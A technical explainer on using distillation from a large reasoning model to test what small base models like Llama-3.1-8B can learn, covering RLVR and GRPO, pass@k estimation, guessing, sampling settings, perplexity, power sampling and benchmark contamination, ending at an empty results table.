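# Distilling a larger model's reasoning traces to test what a smaller base model can learn

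## What the experiment asks and how it works

Reasoning distillation means training a small language model on worked solutions written by a much larger model. Developers mostly use it to build cheap models that are good at mathematics and programming, but it can also test what a small model can learn. In reinforcement learning, a program checks a model's own attempts, and training makes the correct ones more likely. This often does little for small models on hard problems. The small model may be unable to learn the reasoning, or it may never have produced a correct solution that training could reward. Fine-tuning the same model on the larger model's solutions helps distinguish these two explanations, because the small model no longer has to find a solution by itself.

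Llama-3.1-8B, a Meta model with eight billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in the network), shows the problem well. In *SimpleRL-Zoo*, Zeng, Huang and colleagues (2025) trained it with reinforcement learning on problems from GSM8K, a collection of grade-school word problems, and MATH, a collection of harder competition problems. Its GSM8K score rose from 39.7% to 79.2%. On the 2024 AIME, an American contest for strong high-school students, it averaged 0.2% over 32 attempts per problem both before and after training. That is about two correct answers in 960 attempts across the 30 problems. Blind guessing would yield about one, since every AIME answer is a whole number from 0 to 999.

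*DeepSeek-R1* (DeepSeek-AI, 2025) reports a much higher score for the same starting model. DeepSeek-AI fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on 800,000 samples from R1, its large reasoning model, and the fine-tuned model solved 50.4% of AIME 2024 problems on a single attempt. This comparison can't settle which method is better because it isn't controlled; among other differences, Zeng and colleagues used only about 8,000 training problems. But it does make it hard to attribute the 0.2% score to the size of the network.

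### Two ways to train on the same problems

A language model computes, for any stretch of text, a probability for every possible next token, a token being a word or a piece of one. Developers first pre-train it to predict a vast quantity of text. The result, before anyone fine-tunes it to follow instructions or to reason, is a *base model*. (The boundary is blurrier than it sounds. Zeng and colleagues point out that the Qwen2.5 base models, from Alibaba, saw a lot of synthetic data in pre-training and already follow instructions and reflect on their own answers.)

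To generate an answer, a program draws the next token at random according to the model's probabilities, appends it, and repeats. This is called *sampling*. Because it is random, the model can get a problem wrong on one run and right on the next. The worked text before the final answer is the *reasoning trace*, or chain of thought. The model's *accuracy* is the average chance that a single attempt is correct.

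*Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards*, or RLVR, works on the model's own samples. The model writes several attempts at a problem, a program compares each final answer with the known one, and training shifts the probabilities towards the attempts that were right. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, write the goal as maximising the expected reward:

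$$J(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{x\sim D}\;\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta(\cdot|x)}\,[\,r(x,y)\,]$$

Here $x$ is a problem from the training set $D$, $\pi_\theta$ is the model with parameters $\theta$, $y$ is an attempt, and $r$ is 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise.

*Distillation*, in the sense that matters here, is supervised fine-tuning on a teacher's traces. The student writes nothing during training. For each token of the teacher's text, training raises the probability that the student gives to that token, which amounts to minimising the negative log-likelihood:

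$$L(\theta)=-\,\mathbb{E}_{x\sim D}\;\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_T(\cdot|x)}\sum_t \log\pi_\theta(y_t\,|\,x,y_{<t})$$

where $\pi_T$ is the teacher and $y_{<t}$ is everything before token $t$. A token to which the student already gave probability 0.5 adds about 0.7 to this sum, and one at 0.01 adds about 4.6, so the pressure is greatest where the student would have written something else.

The two formulas are more alike than they look. The gradient of $J$, the direction in which RLVR moves the parameters, is the average of $r\,\nabla\log\pi_\theta(y|x)$ over the model's own attempts. RLVR therefore makes a correct attempt more likely, just as distillation makes a teacher's trace more likely. The methods differ in who wrote the text and in what happens when none of it is correct.

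In practice most of the experiments use an algorithm called GRPO, which scores each attempt against the others in its group:

$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\text{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

Suppose one attempt in a group of eight is correct. The mean reward is 0.125, the correct attempt gets a weight of about +2.6, and each of the others gets about −0.4. If all eight are wrong, every reward equals the mean, so every numerator is zero and the problem contributes nothing to the reward-driven update. The distillation loss supplies a target at every token, even for a problem where all eight attempts would fail. R1 averaged 8,793 tokens of reasoning per problem on a set of competition problems from 2024.

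Distillation is much older than its use on reasoning traces. In 2006 Bucilă, Caruana and Niculescu-Mizil trained small models on data labelled by a larger ensemble. In 2015 Hinton, Vinyals and Dean gave the method its name and its usual form, in which the student learns the teacher's output probabilities as well as its final choices. Reasoning traces came into use after Wei and colleagues showed in 2022 that large models answered better when prompted to write out intermediate steps. The same year, Zelikman and colleagues fine-tuned a model on those of its own traces that had reached the right answer. Stanford's Alpaca (2023) showed that copying a stronger model's answers to general instructions was cheap, at under $500 for 52,000 examples. Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues then found that such imitations picked up ChatGPT's style but not its factual accuracy, and closed little of the gap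 on tasks the examples did not cover. A student's traces might likewise only look like good reasoning. *Reinforcement Learning vs. Distillation* (Kim, Shrestha and colleagues, 2025) recounts that by the end of 2024 several groups were distilling from models that had learned to reason through reinforcement learning.

### Three explanations for a failed run

When RLVR barely changes a base model's performance, there are three possible explanations, each leading to different expectations. The network may be unable to learn the reasoning at all. It may be able to learn the reasoning but never sample a success, which is an *exploration failure*. Or it may already sample successes, but so rarely that they almost never appear during training.

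| Explanation | Sampling the base model many times | RLVR | Distillation |
|---|---|---|---|
| The network cannot learn the reasoning | No successes beyond lucky guesses | No gain | The student may fit the traces, but new problems stay unsolved |
| Exploration failure | No successes beyond lucky guesses | No gain | Accuracy rises on new problems |
| Successes are rare | A few in hundreds or thousands of attempts | Some gain, if training draws enough attempts | Accuracy rises on new problems |

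The RLVR column has the same entry for an incapable network and an exploration failure, so more reinforcement learning of the same kind won't distinguish them, but distillation might. Distillation cannot distinguish an exploration failure from rare success. That requires repeated sampling, usually measured with pass@k, the share of problems solved at least once in k attempts.

DeepSeek-AI leaned towards blaming this failure on the models' limited capacity. Early in the project, it tried reinforcement learning on models with 7 billion and 16 billion parameters, saw no meaningful improvement on AIME, and moved to larger models, where the method worked. *DeepSeek-R1* concludes that reinforcement learning from a base model depends heavily on the model's capacity. Other results fit this conclusion poorly if capacity means size. The same paper describes a later run on Qwen2-Math-7B that reached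 22.3% on AIME 2024, against 7.9% for the instruction-tuned version. *100 Days After DeepSeek-R1* (2025), a survey of attempts to replicate R1, lists Xiaomi's 7-billion-parameter MiMo-7B at 56.4% after reinforcement learning alone, slightly above the 55.5% of a similarly sized Qwen model that DeepSeek-AI had distilled from R1. These models differed in pre-training and training recipe, and either could explain much of the difference in scores.

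Results also depend on the choice of training problems. Zeng and colleagues trained Mistral-7B on easy, medium and hard sets and got worse results as the difficulty rose. On the hard set, the model seldom earned a reward, and its answers grew longer but no more accurate until training collapsed. The network was the same in each run, so at least part of the failure on the hard set came from earning too few rewards.

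Kim and colleagues note that a language model gives every possible text some probability above zero, so even a correct solution it seems never to find would turn up eventually. They therefore treat a problem as within a model's reach only if a single attempt succeeds with a probability above a small threshold, typically between one in a hundred and one in a thousand. At one in a thousand, there is about a 77% chance that 256 attempts will contain no success, and a training group of eight will contain one about once in 125 groups.

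Experiments have differed on whether GRPO can improve a model using problems it has repeatedly failed. *Reinforcement Learning from Rich Feedback with Distributional DAgger* (2026) describes a training set of 738 problems that the instruction-tuned Qwen3-4B had failed in all of 512 attempts. GRPO did not change the model's scores. *Making Expert Reasoning Learnable with Self-Distillation* (2026) used a looser filter, with problems that Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct had failed 32 times each. It notes that GRPO should have had no effect if the problems were truly out of reach, but that in practice the model may still sample a few correct attempts and learn from them.

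RLVR may barely improve performance on problems the base model rarely solves. Kim and colleagues took Qwen2.5-1.5B-Math, sorted its training problems by how often the base model solved them in 256 attempts, and compared success rates before and after RLVR. Problems solved one to four times improved by only 0.6 percentage points on average, compared with 0.5 points for problems never solved and 36.6 points for those solved 65 to 128 times. They suggest that a small group of attempts at a hard problem usually contains no success, so easier problems determine the direction of the update, which can make the rare correct solution even rarer. The "Some gain" in the table is therefore not a firm prediction, and a flat RLVR curve is only weak evidence that the base model has no rare successes.

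### Why the teacher is usually much larger

The teacher has to supply correct solutions to problems that the student fails. The easiest source is a far more capable model, which in practice has usually meant a far bigger one. R1's base model has 671 billion parameters, more than eighty times as many as Llama-3.1-8B, and R1 solves 79.8% of AIME 2024 problems on a single attempt.

A teacher doesn't have to be larger than the student to be useful. Kim and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-1.5B-Math on its own correct answers, and its accuracy on held-out MATH problems barely moved, from 62.6% to 63.4%. When they used correct answers from a copy of the same model that had been through RLVR, accuracy rose to 74.2%, close to the copy's own 74.8%. The student already had plenty of correct answers of its own, so the gain came from the better traces. On problems the student never solves, this kind of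 self-training has no correct answers to use, and an outside teacher is necessary.

A stronger teacher's traces contain facts and techniques that may be new to the student, as well as habits such as checking a result or abandoning an approach that isn't working. If the student improves, the gain could come from either the new knowledge or the habits.

### Latent capacity, teaching and elicitation

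A model's current behaviour is what it does when someone samples from it today, and its *latent capacity* is what the same network could do after suitable training. Llama-3.1-8B scores 0.2% on AIME 2024. The distilled version scores 50.4%, which is a lower bound on the network's latent capacity on that test.

"Or more" matters because no experiment measures latent capacity directly. A successful training run shows the least a model can learn, but a failed run doesn't show the most it can learn, since another method might have succeeded. In the experiment with 738 unsolved problems, ordinary fine-tuning on reference solutions left the student below its starting point on most benchmarks, which on its own would suggest that the network cannot learn. *Reinforcement Learning from Rich Feedback with Distributional DAgger* proposes a different way to train on the same solutions, and with that method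 the larger Qwen3-8B did not fall below its starting point. Successes in the last column of the table are therefore much stronger evidence that a model has the capacity than failures are that it lacks it.

Latent capacity also doesn't show whether the model had the ability before training. Training can *teach*, by adding something the model lacked, or *elicit*, by getting the model to reliably use something it already had. *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (Zhang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) gives a clear example of elicitation. It compares Qwen3-4B-Base with a version trained by reinforcement learning, using 120 AIME problems to measure how much of the trained version's gain various small interventions could recover. Forcing the base model to begin its answer with "Alright", without any training, recovered 35% of the gain. The word contains no mathematics, so the base model must already have had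 the ability behind that part of the gain. Replacing the base model's token with the trained model's wherever their top choices differed, at roughly 4% of positions, recovered 90.5%. This result is harder to interpret, because a single token at the right moment in a proof can supply the idea that the base model was missing.

Researchers disagree about whether RLVR ever does more than elicit abilities the base model already has. Yue and colleagues argue that it doesn't, at least in its current form. Given enough attempts, their base models solved more problems than the versions trained with RLVR, while a distilled model solved more than its base at every number of attempts. Zeng and colleagues found the opposite for Mistral-Small-24B, where the trained model stayed 13 to 30 points ahead even at 128 attempts. Kim and colleagues agree with Yue's group about which problems become solvable, but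 they take the gap between 63.4% and 74.2% as a sign that RLVR produces better solutions than the base model could. Distillation can clearly both elicit existing abilities and teach new ones. A model can learn a great deal from 800,000 samples, so Llama's 50.4% on the AIME is not evidence that the base model could already solve half the problems and needed only a little training to show it.

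## Measuring what the base model already samples

The experiment starts by sampling the base model many times on each problem to see which problems it ever solves. The result depends on the number of attempts, the sampling settings and what the experimenter accepts as a solution.

### Pass@k and its estimator

Suppose a model solves problem $i$ with probability $p_i$ on a single attempt. It then fails $k$ independent attempts in a row with probability $(1-p_i)^k$, and pass@k is the average chance of at least one success over the $N$ problems in a test:

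$$\text{pass@}k=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left[1-(1-p_i)^k\right]$$

At $k=1$ this is the model's accuracy. Nobody knows the true $p_i$, so the experimenter draws $n$ attempts, counts $c$ successes and estimates from those. Yue and colleagues use an estimator that Chen and colleagues introduced in 2021 for models that write code:

$$1-\binom{n-c}{k}\Big/\binom{n}{k}$$

The ratio is the share of all sets of $k$ attempts, chosen from the $n$, that contain no success. If one attempt in 16 was correct, half of all sets of eight include it, so the estimate of pass@8 is 0.5. Substituting $1/16$ for $p_i$ in the first formula gives only 0.40. That shortcut is too low on average, whereas the estimator is unbiased, so its errors average out to zero over many repetitions.

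When $k$ equals $n$, the estimator can only return 0 or 1 for each problem, so a pass@k curve is noisiest there. Yue's group set $n$ to the largest $k$ on each curve, which puts the noisiest point at the right-hand end. On a 30-problem exam such as the AIME, one correct sample on an otherwise unsolved problem raises that point by 3.3 percentage points.

Two models can rank differently on accuracy and pass@k. Kim and colleagues give an example with three problems. One model solves them with probabilities 0.9, 0.9 and 0.003, and the other solves each with probability 0.5. The first model has higher accuracy (60% against 50%), but the second has higher pass@256 (practically 100% against 85%).

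### What zero successes can rule out

Since a language model's probabilities never reach exactly zero, "the model does not sample a solution" is always short for "it did not sample one in this many attempts". If all $n$ attempts fail, the largest success rate still compatible with that result at 95% confidence solves $(1-p)^n=0.05$:

$$p_{\max}=1-0.05^{1/n}$$

For 256 attempts this is about 0.012, the figure that Kim's group gives. A convenient approximation is $3/n$.

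| Attempts, all failed | Success rate still possible (95% confidence) |
|---|---|
| 32 | 8.9% |
| 128 | 2.3% |
| 256 | 1.2% |
| 512 | 0.58% |
| 1,024 | 0.29% |
| 2,048 | 0.15% |

Kim's group drew 256 attempts, which is not quite enough to show that a problem is out of reach even by their looser threshold of one success in a hundred. Their stricter threshold of one in a thousand would take about 3,000 attempts.

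If a model's true success rate on a problem is 0.003, the chance of at least one success in 256 attempts is $1-0.997^{256}\approx 0.54$, so two experimenters testing the same model could easily disagree, by chance, about whether it ever solves the problem. Their disagreement matters little for a GRPO run with groups of eight, because only about one group in 42 would contain a success.

The table also helps explain why the two GRPO experiments on previously failed problems had different results. If the model solves a problem 5% of the time, there is a 19% chance that it fails all 32 attempts and the problem passes a 32-failure filter. A third of the groups of eight samples for that problem would then contain a success. A filter that requires 512 failures practically excludes such problems.

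The 95% applies to a single problem. When an experimenter selects the zero-success problems from a training set of thousands, some will be problems the model can occasionally solve but missed by chance. The model will solve some of those in the next 256 attempts even without training. If the experimenter then samples only the trained model, they will credit those successes to the training. Drawing a second batch from the untrained model shows how many successes to expect by chance.

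### How the settings move the result

Yue's group sampled at temperature 0.6 and top-p 0.95, allowed up to 16,384 tokens per attempt, and put no worked examples in the prompt. They drew 1,024 attempts per problem on AIME 2024 and on AMC23, another set of competition problems, and 128 on GSM8K, MATH500 (a 500-problem sample of MATH) and Minerva, a set of science and mathematics questions. On the Olympiad benchmark they drew 128 attempts per problem from the Qwen models and 1,024 from Llama-3.1-8B, the weaker model. "Unsolved" means a success rate below about 2.3% where they drew 128 attempts and below about 0.3% where they drew 1,024.

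*Temperature* controls how strongly sampling favours the likelier tokens. At temperature $T$, the program raises every token's probability to the power $1/T$ and rescales. *Top-p* then discards unlikely tokens. At 0.95, the program keeps the smallest set of top tokens whose probabilities add up to at least 95%. Together they can remove fairly likely tokens. If the model gives one token 90% and another 10%, a temperature of 0.6 cuts the second token's share to 2.5%. The first now exceeds 95% by itself, so top-p deletes the second. If the correct solution needed that token, no number of attempts would find it, even though the model gives every text some probability.

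Yue's group found that the base model did worse at temperatures above 1.0, where its text became less coherent, and they chose 0.6 because both the base and the RLVR models reasoned best there. Temperature can have a very large effect on accuracy. Karan and Du (2025), in *Reasoning with Sampling*, report that Qwen2.5-Math-7B solved 49.6% of MATH500 with ordinary sampling and 69.0% at a low temperature. But a low temperature helps most when the model's most likely approach is correct. If the solution starts with an unlikely step, a low temperature can eliminate the rare successes. It therefore makes sense to sample the hardest problems at more than one temperature before counting them as unsolved. Kim's group sampled their base models at 0.9, choosing each token from the 50 most likely, to get diverse answers.

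Attempts cut off by the token limit count as failures. Zhang and colleagues allowed 8,192 tokens, and 12.2% of Qwen3-4B-Base's AIME responses contained no final answer. The model's responses averaged only 3,248 tokens, so a longer limit would probably not have helped most of the responses without an answer. Of all the responses, 6.7% ended in repetition, which can fill any limit.

A base model can also fail on format, because the checking program looks for the final answer in a particular place, usually a LaTeX box, and the model may not put it there. Experimenters often show a base model a few solved examples to prevent this. Yue's group left them out because examples might improve the reasoning, and gave base and trained models the same prompt. The base models often wrote unformatted or nonsensical responses, but with enough attempts they still produced correct, properly formatted ones.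 If only one response in five has a readable answer, the measured success rate is a fifth of what it would otherwise be and finding a success takes about five times as many attempts, which lowers pass@1 far more than pass@1,024.

Scores for the same model therefore vary a good deal between papers. Qwen2.5-7B has a pass@1 on MATH500 of 34.5% in one of Yue's experiments and 49.8% with Karan and Du's ordinary sampling. Its pass@256 in Yue's experiment was 96.2%, so the low pass@1 is weak evidence about which problems it can solve. Kim's group tried three prompt formats for Qwen2.5-3B and kept the bare question, which worked best. In Zhang's experiment, forcing the single word "Alright" also raised the number of AIME problems solved at least once in 16 attempts from 36 to 42 out of 120. It is worth trying a few prompts and counting unreadable answers separately from wrong ones before concluding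 that a base model lacks successes.

### Lucky guesses and unsound traces

Many attempts also give a model many chances to guess. With 1,000 possible answers to an AIME problem, the chance that 256 uniformly random guesses include the right one is

$$1-\left(\frac{999}{1000}\right)^{256}\approx 0.23$$

With 1,024 blind guesses, the chance of hitting a problem's correct answer at least once is 0.64. On a 30-problem exam, guessing would therefore "solve" about 19 problems with 1,024 attempts each, and about seven with 256. Yue's group list 23 of the 30 AIME 2024 problems as solvable for Qwen2.5-7B, and their curve for that model on the exam extends to 1,024 attempts. Taken alone, that count is uncomfortably close to the 19 expected from guessing.

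Models don't guess uniformly, however, and one result suggests that the calculation overstates how often they guess correctly by chance. Kim's group found that Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B solved 17 of the 30 problems on the 2025 AIME after 256 attempts per problem, and still 17 after 512. If its failed attempts had been uniform guesses, the additional 256 should have hit about three of the 13 remaining answers.

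Guessing is much easier when there are fewer possible answers. Dragoi, Pintilie and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Pass@k*, tested Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on probability problems whose answers took only 30 different values. Given 8,192 attempts per problem, the model solved all of them. Dragoi's group propose counting only problems that a model solves with at least a stated reliability $\tau$:

$$\text{Cover@}\tau=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbf{1}\{p_i\ge\tau\}$$

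They also show that pass@k is a weighted average of Cover@τ over all values of τ, with weights $k(1-\tau)^{k-1}$. The mean τ under these weights is $1/(k+1)$, so pass@256 mostly reflects success rates around 0.4%, and a larger $k$ puts more weight on rates closer to zero. In their main comparisons they set τ to 0.2 and 0.8. Those values are suitable for measuring reliability but too strict for testing whether RLVR has anything to reward, since training can use a success that occurs once in a hundred attempts. A threshold somewhat above the guessing rate is better for that test, such as 1% for the AIME, which is ten times the rate of blind guessing.

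Yue's group checked more directly by reading every trace that led to a correct answer on the hardest GSM8K problems the base model could solve, those where its accuracy was above zero but below 5%. At least one trace was sound for 24 of the 25 problems.

For AIME 2024, they first removed problems that looked easy to guess. They had Qwen2.5-7B answer each problem many times without reasoning and dropped those it got right occasionally but less than 5% of the time, which left 18 of the 30. With reasoning allowed, the base model solved seven of the 18 at least once but less than 5% of the time. One of the seven was ambiguous because the trace skipped steps, and five of the other six had at least one sound trace.

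These checks make it unlikely that the base model's rare successes are all luck. But the five-out-of-six result comes from a very small sample, which excludes the 12 problems that the filter removed. The 95% confidence interval for the true share runs from 36% to over 99%. The check also requires only one sound trace per problem, whereas RLVR rewards every correct answer. If most of a problem's successes are unsound, training mostly reinforces bad reasoning.

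It can be hard to tell whether a trace is sound. Yue's group print one sampled solution to a hard AIME problem, which they picked by hand from 2,048 samples as correct. The problem describes 900 residents who own up to four kinds of object and asks how many own all four. After two failed tries, the model sets up a valid equation, but it then adds 195, 367, 562 and 900 to get 1,924 instead of 2,024, and treats 437 plus 468 as 805 instead of 905. The two errors cancel, so the answer, 73, is right. Whether a reader accepts this trace would depend on whether they check only the method or every line.

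Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, build trace checking into the metric. Their CoT-Pass@K uses the estimator above but replaces $c$ with $d$, the number of attempts in which both the answer and the reasoning are correct:

$$\text{CoT-Pass@}K=1-\binom{n-d}{K}\Big/\binom{n}{K}$$

The researchers had hundreds of thousands of traces, too many to read by hand, so they used an eight-billion-parameter Qwen model, distilled from a later version of R1, to judge each trace several times. They then computed the result under three rules, accepting a trace if any verdict was favourable, if most were, or only if all were.

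On AIME 2024 and 2025, many correct answers from the base model, Qwen2.5-32B, did not count under CoT-Pass@K, which also requires correct reasoning. The base model caught up with a version trained by RLVR under ordinary pass@k, but it stayed behind under CoT-Pass@K at every $K$ up to 1,024. On MATH500 and AMC23, the stricter metric changed the results much less, since the base model found sound solutions within a few attempts.

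This is slightly at odds with the hand checks, in which most of the hard AIME problems had a sound trace. The two groups used different models, and Yue's filter had already removed the problems that were easiest to guess, which may account for much of the disagreement. The judge may also contribute, since Wen's group confirmed some of its verdicts by hand but acknowledges that it is sometimes inconsistent. Its mistakes matter more at large $K$, because one wrongly accepted trace among the $K$ samples is enough to count a problem as solved. If a judge accepted 2% of flawed traces, and a model reached the right answer by flawed reasoning 50 times, the chance that the judge would accept at least one of those traces would be 64%.

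Guessing is less of a problem with programming tasks, because a program has to pass a whole set of tests, which Yue's group consider nearly impossible to do by luck. Their coding results showed the same pattern as their mathematical ones, which is perhaps better evidence against the guessing explanation than the few AIME traces.

### Perplexity as a second measure

Sampling reveals nothing about a solution that never turns up. *Perplexity* avoids this limitation, because it measures how well a model predicts a text that already exists, whoever wrote it. For a problem $x$ and a response $y$ of $T$ tokens,

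$$\text{PPL}(y\,|\,x)=\exp\left(-\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log P(y_t\,|\,x,y_{<t})\right)$$

A perplexity of 1 means the model assigned a probability of 1 to each token in the text. At a perplexity of 2, its average uncertainty per token was the same as for a choice between two equally likely tokens.

Yue's group used perplexity to test whether RLVR had led a model to write anything the base model would not have written. They picked two AIME 2024 problems at random and collected 16 responses to each from Qwen2.5-7B, 16 from its RLVR-trained version, and eight from OpenAI's o1 for comparison. They then computed the perplexity of every response under the base model. The trained model's responses fell in the lower part of the base model's own range, so they looked like text the base model tends to write. The group take this as evidence that the trained model's reasoning paths already existed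 in the base model.

Two problems are too few to support a general claim, but Karan and Du made a similar comparison on all of MATH500. They measured average log-probability per token, which carries the same information as perplexity, and found that the RLVR model's responses were concentrated where Qwen2.5-Math-7B's probabilities were highest. This makes the pattern more credible for problems of that level, but it may not hold for problems the base model never solves.

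Even with more data, perplexity would not give a success rate. Any particular long text is extremely improbable, and 1,000 tokens at a perplexity of 1.2 have a joint probability of about $10^{-79}$. A model can still solve problems because a vast number of different texts are correct, but perplexity doesn't measure how many. Low perplexity is also compatible with an exploration failure, because an average can hide a single decisive step. Suppose every correct solution contains one token to which the base model gives a probability of one in a million. In a 1,000-token trace, that token raises the perplexity by only about 1.4%, yet the model would find the solution about once in a million attempts.

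### Drawing more from an untrained model

If a base model can produce good solutions but rarely does, a better sampling method might produce them more often without any training. Karan and Du's *power sampling* aims to draw each full response $y$ with probability proportional to $p(y)^\alpha$, where $p(y)$ is the base model's probability for that response. With $\alpha=4$, a response twice as probable as another under the base model becomes 16 times as likely to appear.

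Power sampling differs from lowering the temperature because it weights complete responses, while temperature acts on one token at a time without regard to what follows. Suppose a model has only three possible responses, one beginning with A with probability 0.44 and two beginning with B with probability 0.28 each. With $\alpha=2$, low-temperature sampling compares the first tokens, $0.44^2$ against $0.56^2$, and chooses B 62% of the time. Power sampling compares the complete responses, $0.44^2$ against $0.28^2+0.28^2$, and chooses A 55% of the time. Karan and Du argue that this suits reasoning, where a token can look promising on average but lead only to weak continuations.

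Computing these probabilities exactly would require adding up every possible response, so the method approximates them with a procedure called Metropolis–Hastings. The program writes a block of 192 tokens, picks a random position in the text so far, and rewrites everything from there to the end of the block. It then replaces the old version $y$ with the new version $y'$ with probability

$$\min\left\{1,\ \left(\frac{p(y')}{p(y)}\right)^{\alpha}\frac{q(y\,|\,y')}{q(y'\,|\,y)}\right\}$$

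where $q(y'|y)$ is the chance of proposing $y'$ when the current text is $y$. After ten such steps it moves on to the next block. At no point does it check the answer.

Qwen2.5-Math-7B reached 74.8% on MATH500 with power sampling, against 49.6% with ordinary sampling and 78.5% after GRPO. The low temperature alone had already reached 69.0%, so the comparison with ordinary sampling overstates what power sampling adds. In Karan and Du's pass@k plots, power sampling started above the base model's ordinary sampling and the two curves met at large $k$, so it found solutions in fewer samples but found few that ordinary sampling would have missed.

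Zhang's group tested power sampling again on newer models and found smaller gains. On MATH-500, it raised Qwen3-4B-Base's accuracy from 71.1% to 73.5%. With eight attempts per problem, however, it solved 400 problems while ordinary sampling solved 408, and it solved only two that ordinary sampling did not. On the AIME, it brought no consistent gain, and the share of responses without a final answer rose from 12.2% to 22.4%. The gain on MATH-500 was smaller partly because Zhang's ordinary sampling already used a temperature of 0.6.

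Power sampling is also slow. On MATH500, it generates nearly nine times as many tokens as one ordinary attempt, and the total grows with the square of the response length. Guo, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Sample Where You Struggle*, attribute the slowness to choosing rewrite positions uniformly, even though the model is uncertain at only a few points, so their version concentrates the rewriting at those points. *Power-SMC* (2026) instead builds the response token by token and reports similar accuracy at 7 to 40 times the speed. These methods can show that a low pass@1 understates a base model's ability. But using the same number of tokens on ordinary attempts looks like a better way to find out whether the model ever solves a problem, at least on Zhang's figures.

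### Contaminated benchmarks

These measurements all assume that the model has not seen the problems before. Pre-training data come largely from the web, where popular benchmarks and their solutions are easy to find. A model that has memorised a solution may reproduce it once in a few hundred attempts, which looks the same as a rare success at reasoning. Checking the trace won't catch this, because memorised solutions are usually sound.

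Wen's group raises the possibility that Qwen2.5-32B may solve MATH-500 and AMC23 problems within a few attempts because they are easy for it or because they were in its training data. Nobody outside Alibaba can easily tell which without knowing what the data contained. The group gives more weight to AIME 2025, which appeared after the model's training data ended. On that exam, the gap in CoT-Pass@K between the base model and its RLVR version was especially wide. This could be because memorization helped the base model on the older tests or because the exams differ in difficulty.

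AIME 2024 is more likely to have been in the Qwen2.5 models' training data, since the exam took place months before their release. Yue's filter for guessable problems doesn't help, because it kept any problem that the model often answered correctly without reasoning, assuming it was probably easy. A correct AIME answer with no working could equally well come from memory. Yue's hand-checked cases are less likely to reflect memorisation, because a model that had firmly memorised a solution would succeed more than 5% of the time.

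Dragoi's group avoided the problem by using OMEGA and Reasoning Gym, collections in which a program generates new problems from templates. A model may have practised the type of problem, but it is much less likely to have seen the particular answer. Later training can also introduce contamination. Zhang's group found AIME problems from 2022 and 2023 in the public dataset they planned to use for reinforcement learning, and removed them before training. A distillation experiment needs the same check on the problems its teacher solves, because otherwise the student may learn the answers to the test problems.

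## Running reinforcement learning so that its failure is informative

Before training, an experimenter can sample the base model repeatedly to estimate how often it solves each problem, and from that, how many correct attempts a reinforcement learning run is likely to produce. If the run produces many and accuracy still doesn't rise, the result is evidence of a problem with the network or the training recipe. If it produces none, the run hasn't tested what the network can learn.

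### One GRPO step

GRPO draws a group of $G$ attempts, often 8 or 16, at every problem in a batch. The normalised score $A_i$ of each attempt (its reward minus the group's mean, divided by the standard deviation) is its weight in the update:

$$g=\sum_{i=1}^{G}A_i\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_i\,|\,x)$$

Suppose $m$ of the attempts are correct. The mean is $m/G$ and the standard deviation is $\sqrt{m(G-m)}/G$, which gives

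$$A_{\text{correct}}=\sqrt{\frac{G-m}{m}},\qquad A_{\text{wrong}}=-\sqrt{\frac{m}{G-m}}$$

*Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Cai, Fang and colleagues, 2026) derives these weights and uses them to show when a problem contributes nothing to training. If $m=0$, the numerators and the standard deviation are all zero. GRPO adds a small constant to the denominator, so each weight is exactly zero, and so is $g$. The same happens when every attempt in the group is correct.

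Only the reward-driven part of the update is zero, and only for that problem. Some recipes add a penalty for drifting from the starting model (a KL penalty) or a bonus for varied output, and these terms can still contribute to the update. Updates from other problems also change the same parameters, so a model can improve on a problem where it has never received a reward, but only through transfer from problems where it has.

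If a single attempt succeeds with probability $p$, the chance that a group contains both a success and a failure is

$$1-(1-p)^G-p^G$$

| Success rate | Mixed groups, 8 attempts | Mixed groups, 32 attempts | Average total weight on correct attempts (groups of 8) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 99% | practically 100% | 3.7 |
| 10% | 57% | 97% | 1.7 |
| 1% | 7.7% | 28% | 0.21 |
| 0.1% | 0.8% | 3.2% | 0.02 |

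A problem that the model solves 1% of the time therefore produces at least one success in about one in 13 groups of eight attempts, and a problem that it solves 0.1% of the time does so in fewer than one in 100. The last column gives the total weight on correct attempts, averaged over all groups, including those that contribute nothing. By this crude measure, which ignores differences in gradient size, a problem that the model solves 50% of the time has about 18 times as much influence on the parameters as one that it solves 1% of the time.

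The same arithmetic applies to a whole run. In one experiment, Yue and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on 2,000 problems from Omni-MATH, a set of olympiad-level questions, with 128 problems per step and eight attempts at each. Over 450 steps, each problem would get about 29 visits and 230 attempts. If success rates stayed constant, a problem with a 1% success rate would have a 90% chance of producing at least one correct attempt during the run, and a problem with a 0.1% rate would have about a 21% chance.

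Hard problems can make up a large part of a training set. *POPE* (Qu, Setlur and colleagues, 2026) reports that Qwen3-4B-Instruct solved fewer than half of the 17,000 problems in the widely used DAPO-MATH-17K collection, given 32 attempts at each. It also notes that many recipes discard all-failed groups to save computing time. DAPO, a popular variant of GRPO, keeps sampling until the batch is full of mixed groups. The reward curve then looks healthy even if the model never learns from half its problems, so it helps to log the number of attempts and the number correct for each problem.

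### What ordinary runs change

Yue and colleagues compared a range of models before and after RLVR on mathematics, programming and problems with images. The trained models did better with a single attempt per problem, but the base models caught up as the number of attempts grew into the tens or hundreds, and then overtook them. On the Minerva benchmark, a 32-billion-parameter base model led its trained version by about nine points at 128 attempts.

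The paper also lists which problems each model solved at least once. On AIME 2024, the trained version of Qwen2.5-7B solved 19 problems, all of them among the 23 that the base model solved. In programming, where lucky guesses are much less likely, the starting model solved 23 of a stretch of about 50 problems, and the trained model solved 20, including one that the starting model didn't. Versions of the paper differ on whether current training "does not" or "rarely" elicits new reasoning patterns, and the programming result fits "rarely" better.

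The run on Omni-MATH shows how the two measures move apart during training. These are GRPO's results in percent, with the held-out problems taken from the same collection:

| Step | Training problems, pass@1 | Training problems, pass@256 | Held-out problems, pass@1 | Held-out problems, pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
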